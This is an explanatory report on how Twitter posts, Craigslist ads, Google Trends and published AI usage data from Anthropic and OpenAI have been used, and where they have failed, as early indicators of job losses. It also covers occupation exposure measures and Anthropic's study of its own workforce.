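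The Twitter job-loss index and official unemployment claims diverged from mid-2014. They still differed when *Social Media as an Alternative to Surveys of Opinions About the Economy* (Conrad, Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence. Nobody has established why, and a weekly count of phrases can't distinguish between the possible causes. Twitter's users may have changed, or they may have started describing job loss in different words. The mix of advertising, news and personal posts may also have shifted.

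The published method suggests why re-estimating the equation every week didn't prevent the break. By mid-2014 the equation would have rested on about 150 equally weighted weeks of data, so each new week made up less than 1 percent of the total. The researchers had found similar results with a rolling one-year window, but that was before the relation broke down. The equation also left out past claims. Including them would have kept the forecasts close to the official figures, but it would not have made the tweets informative again.

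In 2010 O'Connor and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.64 between the tone of tweets containing the word "jobs" and the University of Michigan's survey index of consumer confidence. Conrad and colleagues reproduced the result and found that the link held through 2011 but had disappeared in the data for 2012 to 2014.

Conrad and colleagues tried to recover the correlation by sorting the tweets. Only 28 percent were about someone's own job, while 27 percent were advertisements and 12 percent were irrelevant, many of them about Steve Jobs. Separating the employment tweets from the rest didn't help, and neither did newer software for scoring tone. The original correlation also depended on averaging the tweets over 30 days and comparing them with survey answers from 50 days later. Slight changes to such settings could change the result greatly, and Conrad and colleagues concluded that the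 original link may have been chance. Ginsberg and colleagues had tried millions of queries, but researchers can also overfit with only a few choices about smoothing and timing if they keep the combination that fits best.

Lee and colleagues' JoblessBERT model later fixed part of the Michigan approach by handling more varied wording and adding past claims, but it can't show what happened to the earlier index in 2014.

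### Craigslist fees and the count of job advertisements

The Conference Board, a business research group, has counted online job advertisements since 2005 in its Help Wanted OnLine series, which covers more than 16,000 sites and removes duplicates. Economists often use the composite help-wanted index, a version adjusted for the long-term move of job advertising to the internet. Until about 2012, this index closely tracked job openings in JOLTS, the official survey.

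Cajner and Ratner (2016), in *A Cautionary Note on the Help Wanted Online Data*, report that over the three years to the end of 2015, openings in JOLTS grew by 48 percent, while the composite index grew by only 4 percent and the unadjusted count of advertisements by 9 percent. An analyst with only the online data would have concluded that employers had almost stopped adding vacancies.

Cajner and Ratner suspected that new fees on Craigslist had distorted the data on online vacancies. Craigslist was one of five job boards that together carried about 60 percent of those vacancies. It had let employers in most cities advertise for free, while competitors typically charged $250 to $500. It then introduced a $25 fee in one group of cities after another, including Detroit and St. Louis in 2012, Baltimore and Cleveland in 2013, Indianapolis in 2014 and Buffalo in 2015.

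This staggered schedule let them separate the effect of the fee from changes in the economy. They used data for 52 metropolitan areas and the equation

h(i,t) = α + α(i) + α(t) + β0·P(i,t) + β1·P(i,t−1) + … + β4·P(i,t−4) + e(i,t)

Here h is the logarithm of the number of advertisements in city i and month t, and P is the Craigslist price in that month and the four months before it. The term α(i) controls for permanent differences between cities, and α(t) controls for anything that affects all cities in a given month, such as a national recession. The β coefficients therefore measure how the number of advertisements changed in cities with a new fee, compared with cities where the price stayed the same. An advertisement that an employer moved to another website would still count, because the series covers nearly all online advertisements.

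By the end of 2015, the price increases had lowered the total number of advertisements by 12 percent and the number of new ones by 22 percent. Without the price increases, the composite index would have risen by about 15 percent instead of 4, still far short of the 48 percent rise in JOLTS. The price increases therefore accounted for about a quarter of the gap between the two measures. Cajner and Ratner published a corrected series, but most of the gap remained unexplained.

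The size of the effect is surprising because a $25 fee is tiny compared with the cost of hiring someone. Bi, Petrosky-Nadeau and colleagues (2026) found a much weaker response to prices in American newspapers between 1900 and 1938, when a 10 percent increase in the cost of an advertisement reduced the number of advertisements by about 0.9 percent. But those newspapers had always charged, and the first fee on a free service may put off employers who were posting advertisements casually or posting the same vacancy many times.

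The distortion also reached policymakers, because the composite index was one of 19 components of the Federal Reserve's Labor Market Conditions Index, as Business Insider reported when Cajner and Ratner published their note. At the end of 2015, Craigslist raised its fee again in some cities, from $25 to $35 or $45. By the following autumn, the Conference Board's count of advertisements had fallen 15 percent in about a year. In *Labor Economists Scratch Their Heads At The Curious Case of Craigslist*, Sotherland and Hershbein (2016) compared the count with other jobs data and argued that demand for workers might be getting stronger, despite fears that machines were taking jobs. Someone looking for early signs of automation that year could easily have mistaken the fall in advertisements for one.

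### Google Trends returns a new sample each day

Google Trends, the public index used in many unemployment nowcasts, is based on a random sample of searches. *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* (Djorno, Santillana and Yang, 2025) explains that Google stores the answer to each request for 24 hours and then draws a new sample. Two people who request the same term, place and dates on different days therefore get different series.

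The difference between downloads depends mainly on how rare the search is. If a sample is expected to contain k searches for a term, the random error is about 1/√k of the true value. With 100 such searches, the error is about 10 percent, and two downloads typically differ by about 14 percent. In a small state where the sample contains only 10, the error is about 32 percent. Google also scales each series to make its highest point 100, so noise in that week changes all the other values.

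*The Proper Use of Google Trends in Forecasting Models* (2021) gives an example of how large the differences can be. Three downloads of searches for "GDP Growth" in Brazil gave different series, and one of them peaked on a different date from the other two. The correlation between two downloads was as low as 0.496. If the noise in each download is independent, that correlation equals the share of the variation that is real:

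variance of signal / (variance of signal + variance of noise)

In a simple regression, random noise in a signal shrinks its coefficient by the noise's share of the signal's variance. If noise made up about half the variance in a download of search data, a forecaster who used it would estimate the effect of searches at about half its true size and might wrongly discard them as useless.

A new Google Trends download is another sample, no better than the last, whereas a revision brings in more information. *A Dynamic Linear Model to Forecast Hotel Registrations in Puerto Rico* (2015) points out that the values for every date change between downloads, including those many years back.

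Google also changed how it collects the data in 2011, 2016 and 2022, and search volumes from January 2022 on are not directly comparable with earlier ones. To protect privacy, it reports a zero whenever searches fall below an undisclosed threshold. The number of zeros in the data that Djorno and colleagues collected rose by 40 percent at the start of 2024. For "nasal congestion" in Alaska, the proportion of zeros roughly doubled between downloads made in February and April of that year. Past searches could not have changed between the downloads, so the likely cause is a change at Google.

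Averaging several downloads reduces the noise, and four independent samples halve it. But Google draws a new sample only once a day, so collecting four takes four days. For a nowcast of weekly claims, that delay could use up most of the time gained over the official figures.

Djorno and colleagues cleaned search data by combining related terms so that fewer fell below the privacy threshold, smoothing each series and removing long-term trends. Adding raw search data made their forecasts of flu hospitalizations worse, while the cleaned data made the national forecasts 58 percent more accurate and the state forecasts 24 percent more accurate. They smoothed each value using only data available at the time. Several earlier studies had also used later data, which makes a forecast look more accurate than it could have been in real use.

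### Five faults and their repairs

*Drift* is a change over time in how a signal relates to the outcome it is meant to track. A *platform artifact* is a movement in the data that the service causes through its product, price, users or measurement, and that doesn't reflect a change in the economy. The 2009 flu wave caused drift without an artifact, because people changed their searches in response to a different disease. Craigslist's fees caused an artifact, which then caused drift between advertisements and vacancies. Sampling noise in Google Trends is an artifact that can occur without drift, because it doesn't push the series in a particular direction.

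The cases involve five faults, and *recalibration*, which means re-estimating the equation as new official figures arrive, repairs some of them better than others.

| Fault | Example | What recalibration can do | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Flu queries chosen from 50 million candidates | Reduce the weight of terms that stop working | A test on new data, with the method fixed in advance |
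| Changed user behavior | Fewer searches about complications in 2009 | Repair most of it, after a delay | Frequent official figures |
| Changed user population | A payroll company gains new clients | Correct the average error if the change is gradual | Counts of users by type, or a fixed group of users |
| Changed product or price | Craigslist's new fees | Adjust to a lasting shift, after a delay | The date of each change and who was affected |
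| Changed measurement | New sampling and more zeros in Google Trends | Adjust to a lasting shift, but not remove noise | Documentation, raw counts, or old and new versions side by side |

A change in the user population may have contributed to the break in the Twitter index, but it has not been proven to have caused any of the four failures. The table's example of this problem comes from ADP's payroll records, where a new client could look like a burst of hiring.

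Recalibration is slow even when official figures arrive every week. Six months after a permanent change, only a quarter of the data in ARGO's 104-week window would come from the new period. In the meantime, ARGO limits its errors by also using the previous week's official figure. Recalibration also carries errors in the official series into the model. A computer problem distorted California's claims figures for September 2013, and a model updated with them would have adjusted to that distortion.

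The more serious limitation is that recalibration needs an official figure for the thing being measured, and an early signal is most valuable where no such figure exists yet. Suppose x is the number of job advertisements on a website, z is the number of vacancies and s is the number of advertisements per vacancy. Then

x = s·z

If advertisements for an occupation fall by 10 percent, forecasters can't tell from that figure alone whether employers have fewer vacancies or are placing fewer advertisements per vacancy. If a new fee is known to have cut advertisements per vacancy by 12 percent, vacancies must have risen by about 2 percent, since 0.90 / 0.88 is 1.02. AI usage data has the same ambiguity, because recorded use can fall when people do less work with AI or when each unit of that work generates less recorded use.

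Outsiders can sometimes estimate s without the company's help. Cajner and Ratner could do it because Craigslist's fees were public and took effect in different cities at different times. If Craigslist had introduced the fee everywhere on the same day, the term for that month in their equation would have combined the fee's effect with everything else that happened in the economy. They would then have needed Craigslist's own records, or an experiment in which the company charged some employers and not others.

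## How AI chat logs are turned into occupation-level measures

AI chat logs don't come with occupation codes. To produce a figure for bookkeepers or programmers, researchers have to decide which conversations to examine, what work each one resembles and which occupations normally do that work. Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and a team studying Microsoft's Copilot have each done this. All three use O\*NET, the Labor Department's database of occupational tasks, but at different levels of detail, and they publish different kinds of results.

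### From a conversation to an occupation

When a bookkeeper asks Claude to fix a script that imports invoices, the request affects the published figures only if Anthropic samples it. For the first Anthropic Economic Index, in February 2025, the company took about a million conversations from a seven-day period and kept those about work, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). The sample covered only the Free and Pro plans, according to eWeek's *Understanding AI's Impact on the Economy*, so it left out business accounts. Later editions added requests that companies' own software sends to Claude through Anthropic's programming interface (API). In its June 2026 edition, Anthropic replaced the seven-day samples with a small sample of conversations from every day.

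Anthropic analyzes the sampled conversations with Clio, a system that Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) presented in *Clio* as a way to study how people use AI without exposing their data. Claude summarizes the conversations, groups similar ones and analyzes the groups. Willison (2024) explains in *Clio* that the aim is to filter out private details long before anyone sees the results. Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights, according to its *Enabling independent research*.

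Clio can discover topics without preset categories, but an occupation-level measure needs them. Claude therefore matches conversations to tasks in O\*NET, which contains about 20,000 of them (Pasricha, 2025, *Analyzing Job Automation and Augmentation*). The bookkeeper's request would probably count as modifying software to correct errors, the most common task on Claude.ai in November 2025, at 6 percent of conversations (Anthropic, 2026). O\*NET assigns that task to computer occupations, so the request would count as computer work.

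Claude also answers a set of questions about each anonymized transcript, including whether the conversation was for work, coursework or personal use, and how the user worked with Claude. Anthropic sorts the ways of working into *automation* and *augmentation*. In automation, the user hands over a task with little further input, perhaps asking for small changes to the result. In augmentation, the user learns something, works through the task with Claude or gets feedback on their own attempt. The conversation counts as automation if the bookkeeper pastes in the script and takes away the corrected version, and as augmentation if the bookkeeper and Claude spend ten messages finding the error together. In November 2025, 45 percent of conversations on Claude.ai were automation and 52 percent augmentation. These labels don't measure the effect on staffing, because a bookkeeper who hands Claude one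 script to correct may be as busy as before.

Because O\*NET links tasks to occupations, Anthropic can add up the conversations by occupation and then by major group. Computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 34 percent of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 and 46 percent of API records. For the first edition of the Index, Anthropic also measured the share of each occupation's tasks that showed some AI use. That share was at least a quarter in about 36 percent of occupations and at least three-quarters in about 4 percent. Every task counted equally, whether it filled half the week or came up twice a year.

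Occupation-level measures leave out tasks that rarely appear in the chats. Anthropic's November sample from Claude.ai contained just over 3,000 tasks, or roughly 15 percent of the O\*NET list, and Anthropic counts a task in its occupation measures only if it reaches a minimum amount of use. Such thresholds protect privacy and remove figures based on a handful of conversations. They also hide the first few people who give a new task to AI, which makes the data less useful as an early signal.

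### OpenAI Signals and the Copilot study

OpenAI launched its own public series, OpenAI Signals, in February 2026 and promised quarterly updates (OpenAI, 2026). According to the data dictionary for the first version, language models classify 100,000 messages a month from adults with consumer accounts. The models label each message as work-related or not, and as asking for information, asking ChatGPT to do something, or expressing a view or feeling. They also assign a topic and, for messages from the United States, an O\*NET *intermediate work activity*.

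An intermediate work activity is broader than a task, and many occupations can share it. OpenAI publishes the share of messages in each activity but no figures for occupations. To estimate those figures, a researcher has to divide each activity's share among the occupations that perform it. A rise in one activity will then raise the measure for all of those occupations, even if usage has changed in only one.

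Another difficulty is that the published figures are shares instead of counts, so they can fall while use grows. If programming messages rose from 20 million out of 100 million to 30 million out of 200 million, their number would grow by half, but their share would fall from 20 to 15 percent. Most of Anthropic's figures are shares too.

The Signals sample is also small when divided by country and activity. Suppose 15,000 of the 100,000 messages came from the United States and a third of those were for work. An activity that made up 1 percent of those work messages would rest on 50 messages. As with Google Trends samples, the random error would be about 1/√50, or 14 percent. The error for the change from one month to the next would be about 20 percent, so a drop of a fifth in a single month could easily be chance. OpenAI also pools the rarest activities into one category and adds random noise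 to its counts to prevent anyone from inferring whether a particular message was in the data.

In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) studied conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They also used intermediate work activities, but classified each conversation twice, by what the user was trying to do and by what the AI did. If the bookkeeper had asked Copilot to explain the error, the user's goal would have been to repair software, while the AI's activity would have been closer to teaching. The distinction matters for displacement because an AI system that teaches bookkeepers to repair scripts might reduce the need for programmers, for trainers or for neither.

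Tomlinson and colleagues also estimated how often Copilot completed an activity and how much of it Copilot could handle. They counted work activities regardless of context, so fixing a family budget at home could count as financial work. Their study covers one period and isn't a continuing series.

| | Anthropic Economic Index | OpenAI Signals | Copilot study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit counted | Conversation or API record | Message | Conversation |
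| O\*NET level | Task | Intermediate work activity (US only) | Intermediate work activity |
| Purpose | Work, coursework or personal | Work or not | Not separated |
| Type of use | Automation or augmentation | Asking, doing or expressing | User's goal and AI's action |
| Figures by occupation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Updates | Irregular | Quarterly | None |

OpenAI also publishes figures on its business customers. According to *Introducing B2B Signals*, these show use by industry, product and business function, but not by occupation.

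### Observed exposure

An occupation's *exposure* is either the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up, or the share that people already use AI for. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) combines the two in a measure called observed exposure. Massenkoff and McCrory, who both work at Anthropic, presented it as a way to identify vulnerable jobs before displacement is visible.

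The theoretical part comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), in which Eloundou and three co-authors gave each O\*NET task a score, β:

- β = 1 if a large language model alone could halve the time the task takes
- β = 0.5 if the model would need additional software to do so
- β = 0 otherwise

Most observed use fits these scores. Tasks with a β of 1 accounted for 68 percent of Claude usage in the first four editions of the Index, and tasks with a β of 0 for only 3 percent. But many tasks with a high β hardly appear in the logs. For example, authorizing prescription refills has a β of 1, but Massenkoff and McCrory never saw Claude do it. They suggest that legal limits, missing software and the need for human checks can keep use below what is technically possible.

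Massenkoff and McCrory count a task as covered if AI could in theory speed it up and if Claude's logs from August and November 2025 contain enough work-related use of it. Fully automated use gets full weight and augmentation half weight. They then average over the occupation's tasks, weighting each by the share of working time it takes. As a formula, the rule is

E = Σ s(k)·c(k)·w(k)

where s(k) is the share of working time spent on task k, c(k) is 1 if the task is covered and 0 if not, and w(k) is 1 for automated use and 0.5 for augmentation. Exposure rises with the share of use that is automated, so a task with both kinds of use falls somewhere in between.

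Take an occupation with four tasks that fill 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of working time. People automate the first task with Claude, use Claude to augment the second and hardly use it for the other two. Observed exposure is then

0.40 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.40 + 0.15 = 0.55

The score counts automated work in full and AI-assisted work at half, so a score of 0.55 doesn't necessarily mean that AI does 55 percent of the work. An occupation with 55 percent of its work automated and no other AI use would score 0.55, but so would one with 10 percent automated and AI assisting with all the rest (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.5). Employers might find it much easier to cut jobs in the first occupation than in the second.

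If people who used to work through the second task with Claude started handing it over completely, exposure would rise from 0.55 to 0.70. If use of Claude for the first task doubled or tripled, exposure would stay at 0.55, because that task already counts in full. The measure can therefore show AI spreading to new tasks, but once a task is covered and automated, it can't show whether ten firms or ten thousand use AI for it. The number of firms could matter more for job losses than the spread to new tasks.

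In the published results, computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75 percent. Customer service representatives rank second, partly because their main tasks increasingly appear in API traffic, where companies build Claude into their own systems. Data entry keyers are at 67 percent. Thirty percent of workers are in occupations that score zero, including cooks, mechanics and bartenders. A zero means there was too little use to reach the threshold, so these occupations may still have some.

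The two parts of the measure differ widely even in the occupations that use AI most. In computer and mathematical occupations, β averages 94 percent and observed exposure averages 33 percent.

Massenkoff and McCrory had to decide how β should enter the calculation, how much use a task needs to count, how to treat tasks with nearly the same wording (they split the counts among those tasks), and how much less augmentation should count than automation. The 0.5 weight for augmentation is an assumption, not an estimate of how many jobs each kind of use displaces. The time shares are also uncertain, because O\*NET surveys record how often workers do a task, not how long it takes.

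Massenkoff and McCrory report that other reasonable choices in building the measure rank occupations in almost the same order. This supports comparing occupations, such as programmers and cooks, at one point in time. But an early warning depends on how a single occupation's score changes from month to month. A stable ranking is weak evidence about those changes, because exposure could double in every occupation without changing the order.

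β itself is also out of date. Eloundou and co-authors scored tasks for a model that could take in about 2,000 words and had no access to recent facts. Models have improved greatly since then, but a task with a β of 0 doesn't count toward observed exposure however much people now use Claude for it. Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that the scores reflect early 2023 and could be updated.

### What the logs leave out

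In Anthropic's data, the bookkeeper's request counts toward computer occupations, not bookkeeping. The logs usually don't include the user's job, so these measures describe the kind of work people do with AI but don't show those people's occupations.

In *Work at the Frontier*, Chin and Richmond (2026), researchers at OpenAI, compared the task in each of more than 800,000 work messages with the sender's job role to measure how often the two differ. Most chat logs don't include job roles, but these users had entered theirs when they signed up for ChatGPT Business. The messages came from their individual accounts.

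About 61.5 percent of the messages were generic, such as writing emails or scheduling meetings. Another 21.8 percent concerned the sender's own occupation, and 16.8 percent concerned another occupation. Among the non-generic messages, 43.5 percent concerned another occupation. That share was 77 percent for customer service workers and 75 percent for designers.

Programming is one of the kinds of work that people in other occupations most often use AI for. Engineering tasks made up 7.4 percent of these people's messages on average, and 28 percent of designers' non-generic messages. A rise in AI use for programming tasks could therefore come from programmers, from designers doing work they used to wait for a programmer to do, or from both.

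The users in Chin and Richmond's study aren't representative of all workers, and they described their own roles. The study sorted roles into only eight broad groups, which probably makes the mismatch between users' roles and the work they do look smaller than it would with hundreds of occupations. For example, a database administrator doing a web developer's work would count as staying within engineering.

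Anthropic found a similar mismatch when it surveyed Claude users in the spring of 2026. Managers made up 23 percent of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4 percent of sessions. Managers were apparently using Claude for other kinds of work.

Messages about an occupation's tasks can come from people outside that occupation, which weakens any link between use and employment. Suppose programmers send 60 of every 100 messages about programming and other workers send 40. A tenth of the programmers then lose their jobs and stop using the service, while the other workers send 10 percent more. The total falls from 100 to 98, so a 10 percent loss of jobs appears as a 2 percent fall in use.

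The public data don't identify employers, so nobody outside the AI companies can check whether firms with heavy use later cut staff. The data also don't record whether a user has a job. If a bookkeeper lost their job and spent the next month practicing with scripts to help find another, a classifier might label the requests as work.

Chat logs also don't record hours worked. Chin and Richmond stress that a message is not an hour of work or a finished project, and that they couldn't see whether anyone used the result or how much time it saved. The number of messages also depends heavily on the product. When people write a blog post or article in Anthropic's chat and Cowork products, the median conversation has 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, which works more independently, the median session that produces a blog post or article has one human prompt. A measure that counts messages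 would give the chat or Cowork conversation about 13 times the weight of the Claude Code session for the same kind of output.

### How old the public data are

Both companies have become faster at publishing. The table compares the period each release covers with the date it came out.

| Release | Usage covered | Published | Delay after the latest data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Economic Index | August 2025 | 15 September 2025 | 2 to 6 weeks |
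| Anthropic Economic Index | 13 to 20 November 2025 | 15 January 2026 | 8 weeks |
| Massenkoff and McCrory | August and November 2025 | 5 March 2026 | 15 weeks |
| Anthropic Economic Index | Early February 2026 | 24 March 2026 | About 6 weeks |
| Anthropic Economic Index | Spring 2026, to early June | 26 June 2026 | About 3 weeks |
| OpenAI Signals, first release | July 2024 to December 2025 | 20 February 2026 | 7 weeks |
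| OpenAI Signals, October update | July 2024 to September 2026 | 26 October 2026 | Under 4 weeks |

The delays in the table are minimums, because the data keep aging until the next release. On 16 November, Anthropic's public dashboard still listed 26 June 2026 as its last update, and its newest figures were more than five months old. Anthropic had published other work on usage in the meantime. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* describes one example, a 5 November analysis of 207,049 research sessions, which covers scientific research and doesn't update the figures for other occupations.

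OpenAI's schedule is more regular. Its October update, *Signals individual data*, added figures for July through September, after an earlier update with data up to June. The September figures were less than four weeks old when they appeared, but the July figures were about twelve weeks old. The series still covers only individual accounts and leaves out business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding product.

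At their fastest, the public usage data arrive about as quickly as the monthly unemployment rate. They are faster only for occupational detail, because official employment figures by occupation take about ten months. Even then, the usage data can't replace those figures, because they count requests to an AI system rather than jobs.

AI companies can see changes in use much sooner than the public can. Anthropic's daily samples show use hour by hour, including a jump in tax questions just before the US filing deadline of 15 April 2026. On 14 April, such questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Someone with access to the internal data could have noticed this within a day or so, while the public learned of it ten weeks later. The data files Anthropic released in June contain only monthly totals, so outsiders still can't follow such changes as they happen.

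Anthropic and OpenAI can also fill some of the gaps in the logs. OpenAI linked messages to job roles for Chin and Richmond's study, and Anthropic linked about 9,700 survey respondents to samples of their own sessions. Either company could ask the same people a few months later whether they still have their jobs, which outside researchers can't do with the published files.

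## Why AI use might rise before job losses, and why it might not

AI usage data could provide early warning of job losses in two ways. It could show a cause, if people hand more of an occupation's work to AI and employers later hire fewer people or lay some off. It could also show a symptom, if people who have lost a job, or expect to, ask a chatbot about severance pay, unemployment benefits or résumés.

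Only AI use that causes job losses could give months of warning. People start asking about severance at about the time of a layoff, so their questions would at best help estimate current job losses, much as Google searches helped forecast unemployment claims. But more steps lie between AI use and the job losses it might cause, and several of those steps might not happen.

### From a first trial to a layoff

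In the simplest account, displacement happens in six steps. Logs show the early steps much better than the later ones. In the table, an *agent* is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

| Step | What happens at the firm | What a log could show |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | A few workers try AI on a task | New users and new tasks, once they pass the privacy thresholds |
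| Routine use | AI becomes part of the working week | Steady use that falls at weekends |
| Automation | Workers or company software hand over whole tasks | A larger share of automated use, more API traffic |
| Reorganization | The firm changes who does what | Indirect traces, such as more requests about supervising agents |
| Fewer hires | Vacancies disappear or stay empty | Nothing direct |
| Layoffs | The firm dismisses workers | Nothing direct, except perhaps closed accounts |

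Public usage data would give a useful warning only if the time between automation and the first drop in hiring were longer than the age of the data, which has ranged from about three weeks to more than five months.

Anthropic's interviews with 58 companies fit this order of events. In *Working with AI* (2026), which shares its title with the Copilot study, people at these companies reported reduced hiring but few layoffs. They said the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganizing roles and workplaces. All of the companies already used Claude, so the interviews can't show how often heavy use leads to fewer hires in the wider economy.

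The study also distinguishes automation that managers impose from experiments that workers start. When managers impose automation, the firm may skip the trial period that would otherwise be visible in usage logs. The first sign in the logs could be a surge of API requests, and job cuts could follow soon after.

### When demand grows with output

Suppose 100 workers each write 10 reports a month, and AI lets each of them write 20. The number of workers needed is total output divided by output per worker:

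- If customers still want 1,000 reports, 1,000 / 20 = 50 workers
- If customers now want 2,000 reports, 2,000 / 20 = 100 workers

AI use rises in both cases. If each report takes the same amount of AI use, logged use would be twice as high in the second case, where nobody loses a job, as in the first, where half the workers lose theirs.

Whether demand grows enough depends on how strongly customers respond to lower prices. Economists measure this by the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. Assume that labor is the only cost, that competition passes the whole saving on to customers and that ε stays constant. Doubling output per worker then halves the price and multiplies employment by

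2^(ε − 1)

Employment falls by 29 percent with an elasticity of 0.5, doesn't change with an elasticity of 1, and rises by 41 percent with an elasticity of 1.5.

Bessen (2019), in *Automation and Jobs*, traced this effect through two centuries of data on the American textile, steel and car industries. Automation first increased employment because demand was highly elastic. Once customers had most of what they wanted, further automation reduced employment. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* adds that new technology can also raise demand by improving quality, customization or speed of delivery.

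This history suggests that AI use alone would be an unreliable early warning of job losses. More automation went with more jobs in the growth phase but fewer jobs in the later phase. A forecaster who had estimated the relationship during the growth phase would have wrongly predicted that further automation would go with more jobs. Usage data don't measure how close customers are to having all they want of a product, so the forecaster would also need data on sales and prices.

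Fortune (2026) reports that in May Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described workers whose jobs are 90 percent automated as spending all their time on the remaining 10 percent and becoming about ten times as productive. Employment would then hold steady only if customers bought ten times as much. But in June Amodei argued that lasting job loss might be an intrinsic property of the technology. If output per worker rises in a year but customers take five years to find uses for the extra output, many people could lose their jobs in the meantime.

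### One remaining human task

Exposure scores add up tasks as if each were separate. In many jobs, though, one badly done task ruins the rest. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the example of a drummer who is mostly on the beat. The economist Michael Kremer built a model of such work in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The quality of the product is the quality of every task multiplied together:

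Q = q1 × q2 × … × qn

Suppose a job has five tasks, each done at a quality of 0.9, and the quality of the output is those five numbers multiplied together, or 0.59. If AI takes over four of the tasks and does them perfectly, the quality of the output rises to 0.9, limited only by the task left to the worker. Improving that task from 0.9 to 0.95 would have added 0.033 to the quality of the output before automation and adds 0.05 now. If nobody does the task, the output is worth nothing. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the economist David Autor, who made the general point in 2015 that automating some steps increases the value of the human steps that remain.

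Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, added the worker's time to this model. When a machine takes over one task, a worker with fixed hours spends more time on the others and does them better. Workers' income can therefore rise under partial automation. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other as in this model.

They also find that automation may be profitable only when firms automate several tasks at once, even if AI improves smoothly. Job losses could then arrive suddenly after a long period in which usage data did not help predict them. If the five tasks above take equal time, the job's observed exposure would rise from 0 to 0.8 as AI took over four of them, without the job being lost. The job could then disappear when AI took over the last task, which would raise exposure by only another 0.2.

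Even if the O-ring argument holds, one remaining task can preserve a job without keeping everyone who does that job employed. If the task took a fifth of each worker's week, one person doing it full-time could in principle now replace five. The other four keep their jobs only if spending more time on the task improves the product enough to matter, or if demand grows.

AI use also depends on the order of tasks. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) found in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that AI tends to take over runs of neighboring steps, and that it does less of a job when the steps it could do are scattered. If AI can do the first three of a job's six steps, a person has to take over from it only once. If the three steps it can do alternate with human steps, someone has to check and pass on the work repeatedly, and using AI may not be worth the trouble. Both jobs have the same theoretical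 exposure when it is averaged over tasks.

The effect on jobs also depends on which tasks AI removes. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) describes work by Klein Teeselink and Carey, who used hundreds of millions of job postings from 39 countries. They found that automation predicted stagnant wages and job losses when it lowered the expertise a job requires, but not when it raised it. If AI takes over a bookkeeper's routine entries, the remaining work requires more expertise, but if it takes over the difficult judgments, less qualified people can do the job. Both changes would appear in a usage log as more AI use for bookkeeping.

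### When job cuts come before AI use

An employer that expects AI to do more next year has a reason to stop hiring this year, especially if training a new employee takes months. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, note that Amazon, Microsoft, IBM, Verizon and other large firms have cited AI as a reason for layoffs since 2025, and that firms expect AI to reduce their headcount. These announcements don't show that AI was already doing the work, because a firm may be acting on a forecast or blaming AI for cuts it would have made anyway. In either case, employment would fall before AI use rose, or without any rise.

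Weak business could also cause both the rise in AI use and the job losses. Hartley and colleagues point out that firms under pressure to cut costs may push their remaining workers to use AI to produce more with less. AI use would then rise most in the occupations that were already shrinking, and someone looking only at the two series could wrongly conclude that AI caused the job losses.

Budgets and rules can also delay AI use. A manager might freeze hiring in October but not get money for AI software until the next year's budget. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), which scores jobs by how easily developers could train AI to do their tasks, notes that automation also depends on whether the wages saved cover the cost of that training. Hartley and colleagues suggest that legal or workplace rules, workplace norms and personal preference may explain why office and administrative workers use AI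 less than their exposure scores would predict. The gap between possible and actual use may last for years, according to Anthropic research described in City AM's *Anthropic*.

If approval to use AI comes late and applies to a whole department, usage could jump from almost nothing to its full level within weeks. The timing of the jump would reflect when the rule changed, and the firm might have decided on its staffing long before then.

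### Anthropic's own workforce

Studying one firm from the inside avoids some of these problems, because its records contain both AI use and hiring. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) did this at their own employer in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, combining employment records, logs of AI use, calendars, surveys and hiring decisions. They suggested that the company could be a leading indicator for the wider economy.

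The junior share of Anthropic's technical staff fell from 21 percent in early 2025 to 14 percent in 2026. Among new technical hires, it fell from 27 to 9 percent. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes enough of the study to put the main events in order:

- December 2025: postings for junior staff begin to fall particularly sharply
- January 2026: staff in core technical functions start to discuss lower demand for juniors
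- March 2026: total hours worked by AI agents exceed those of employees
- April 2026: engineering and research teams have given junior hiring less priority, and about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software managers report hiring less because of AI
- August 2026: agents work six hours for every hour that employees work

On these dates, junior postings fell about three months before agents' hours overtook employees' hours. That doesn't prove hiring moved first, because agents' hours must have been rising before the crossover, and the crossover itself has no special economic meaning. To measure a lead, a researcher would have to find the month in which each series began to change.

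The measure of agents' hours is also rough. The August figure covers only sessions that employees direct. The March total also included agents that run on their own, according to a Chinese account of the study, 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The August figure leaves out waits of more than 30 minutes and is based on a 40-hour work week for employees. Shorter waits apparently count as agents' working time. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that agents spent 80 percent of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person.

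A comparison within the company is more informative than the dates. The number of junior staff grew more slowly in roles where people used Claude for more complex work. Hiring managers also put more weight on judgment and autonomy and less on technical expertise. Hochstein (2026) connects the two findings in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, saying that agents can now do the well-defined tasks junior engineers usually carry out, but managers don't yet trust agents to decide what to do, which is the work of senior engineers.

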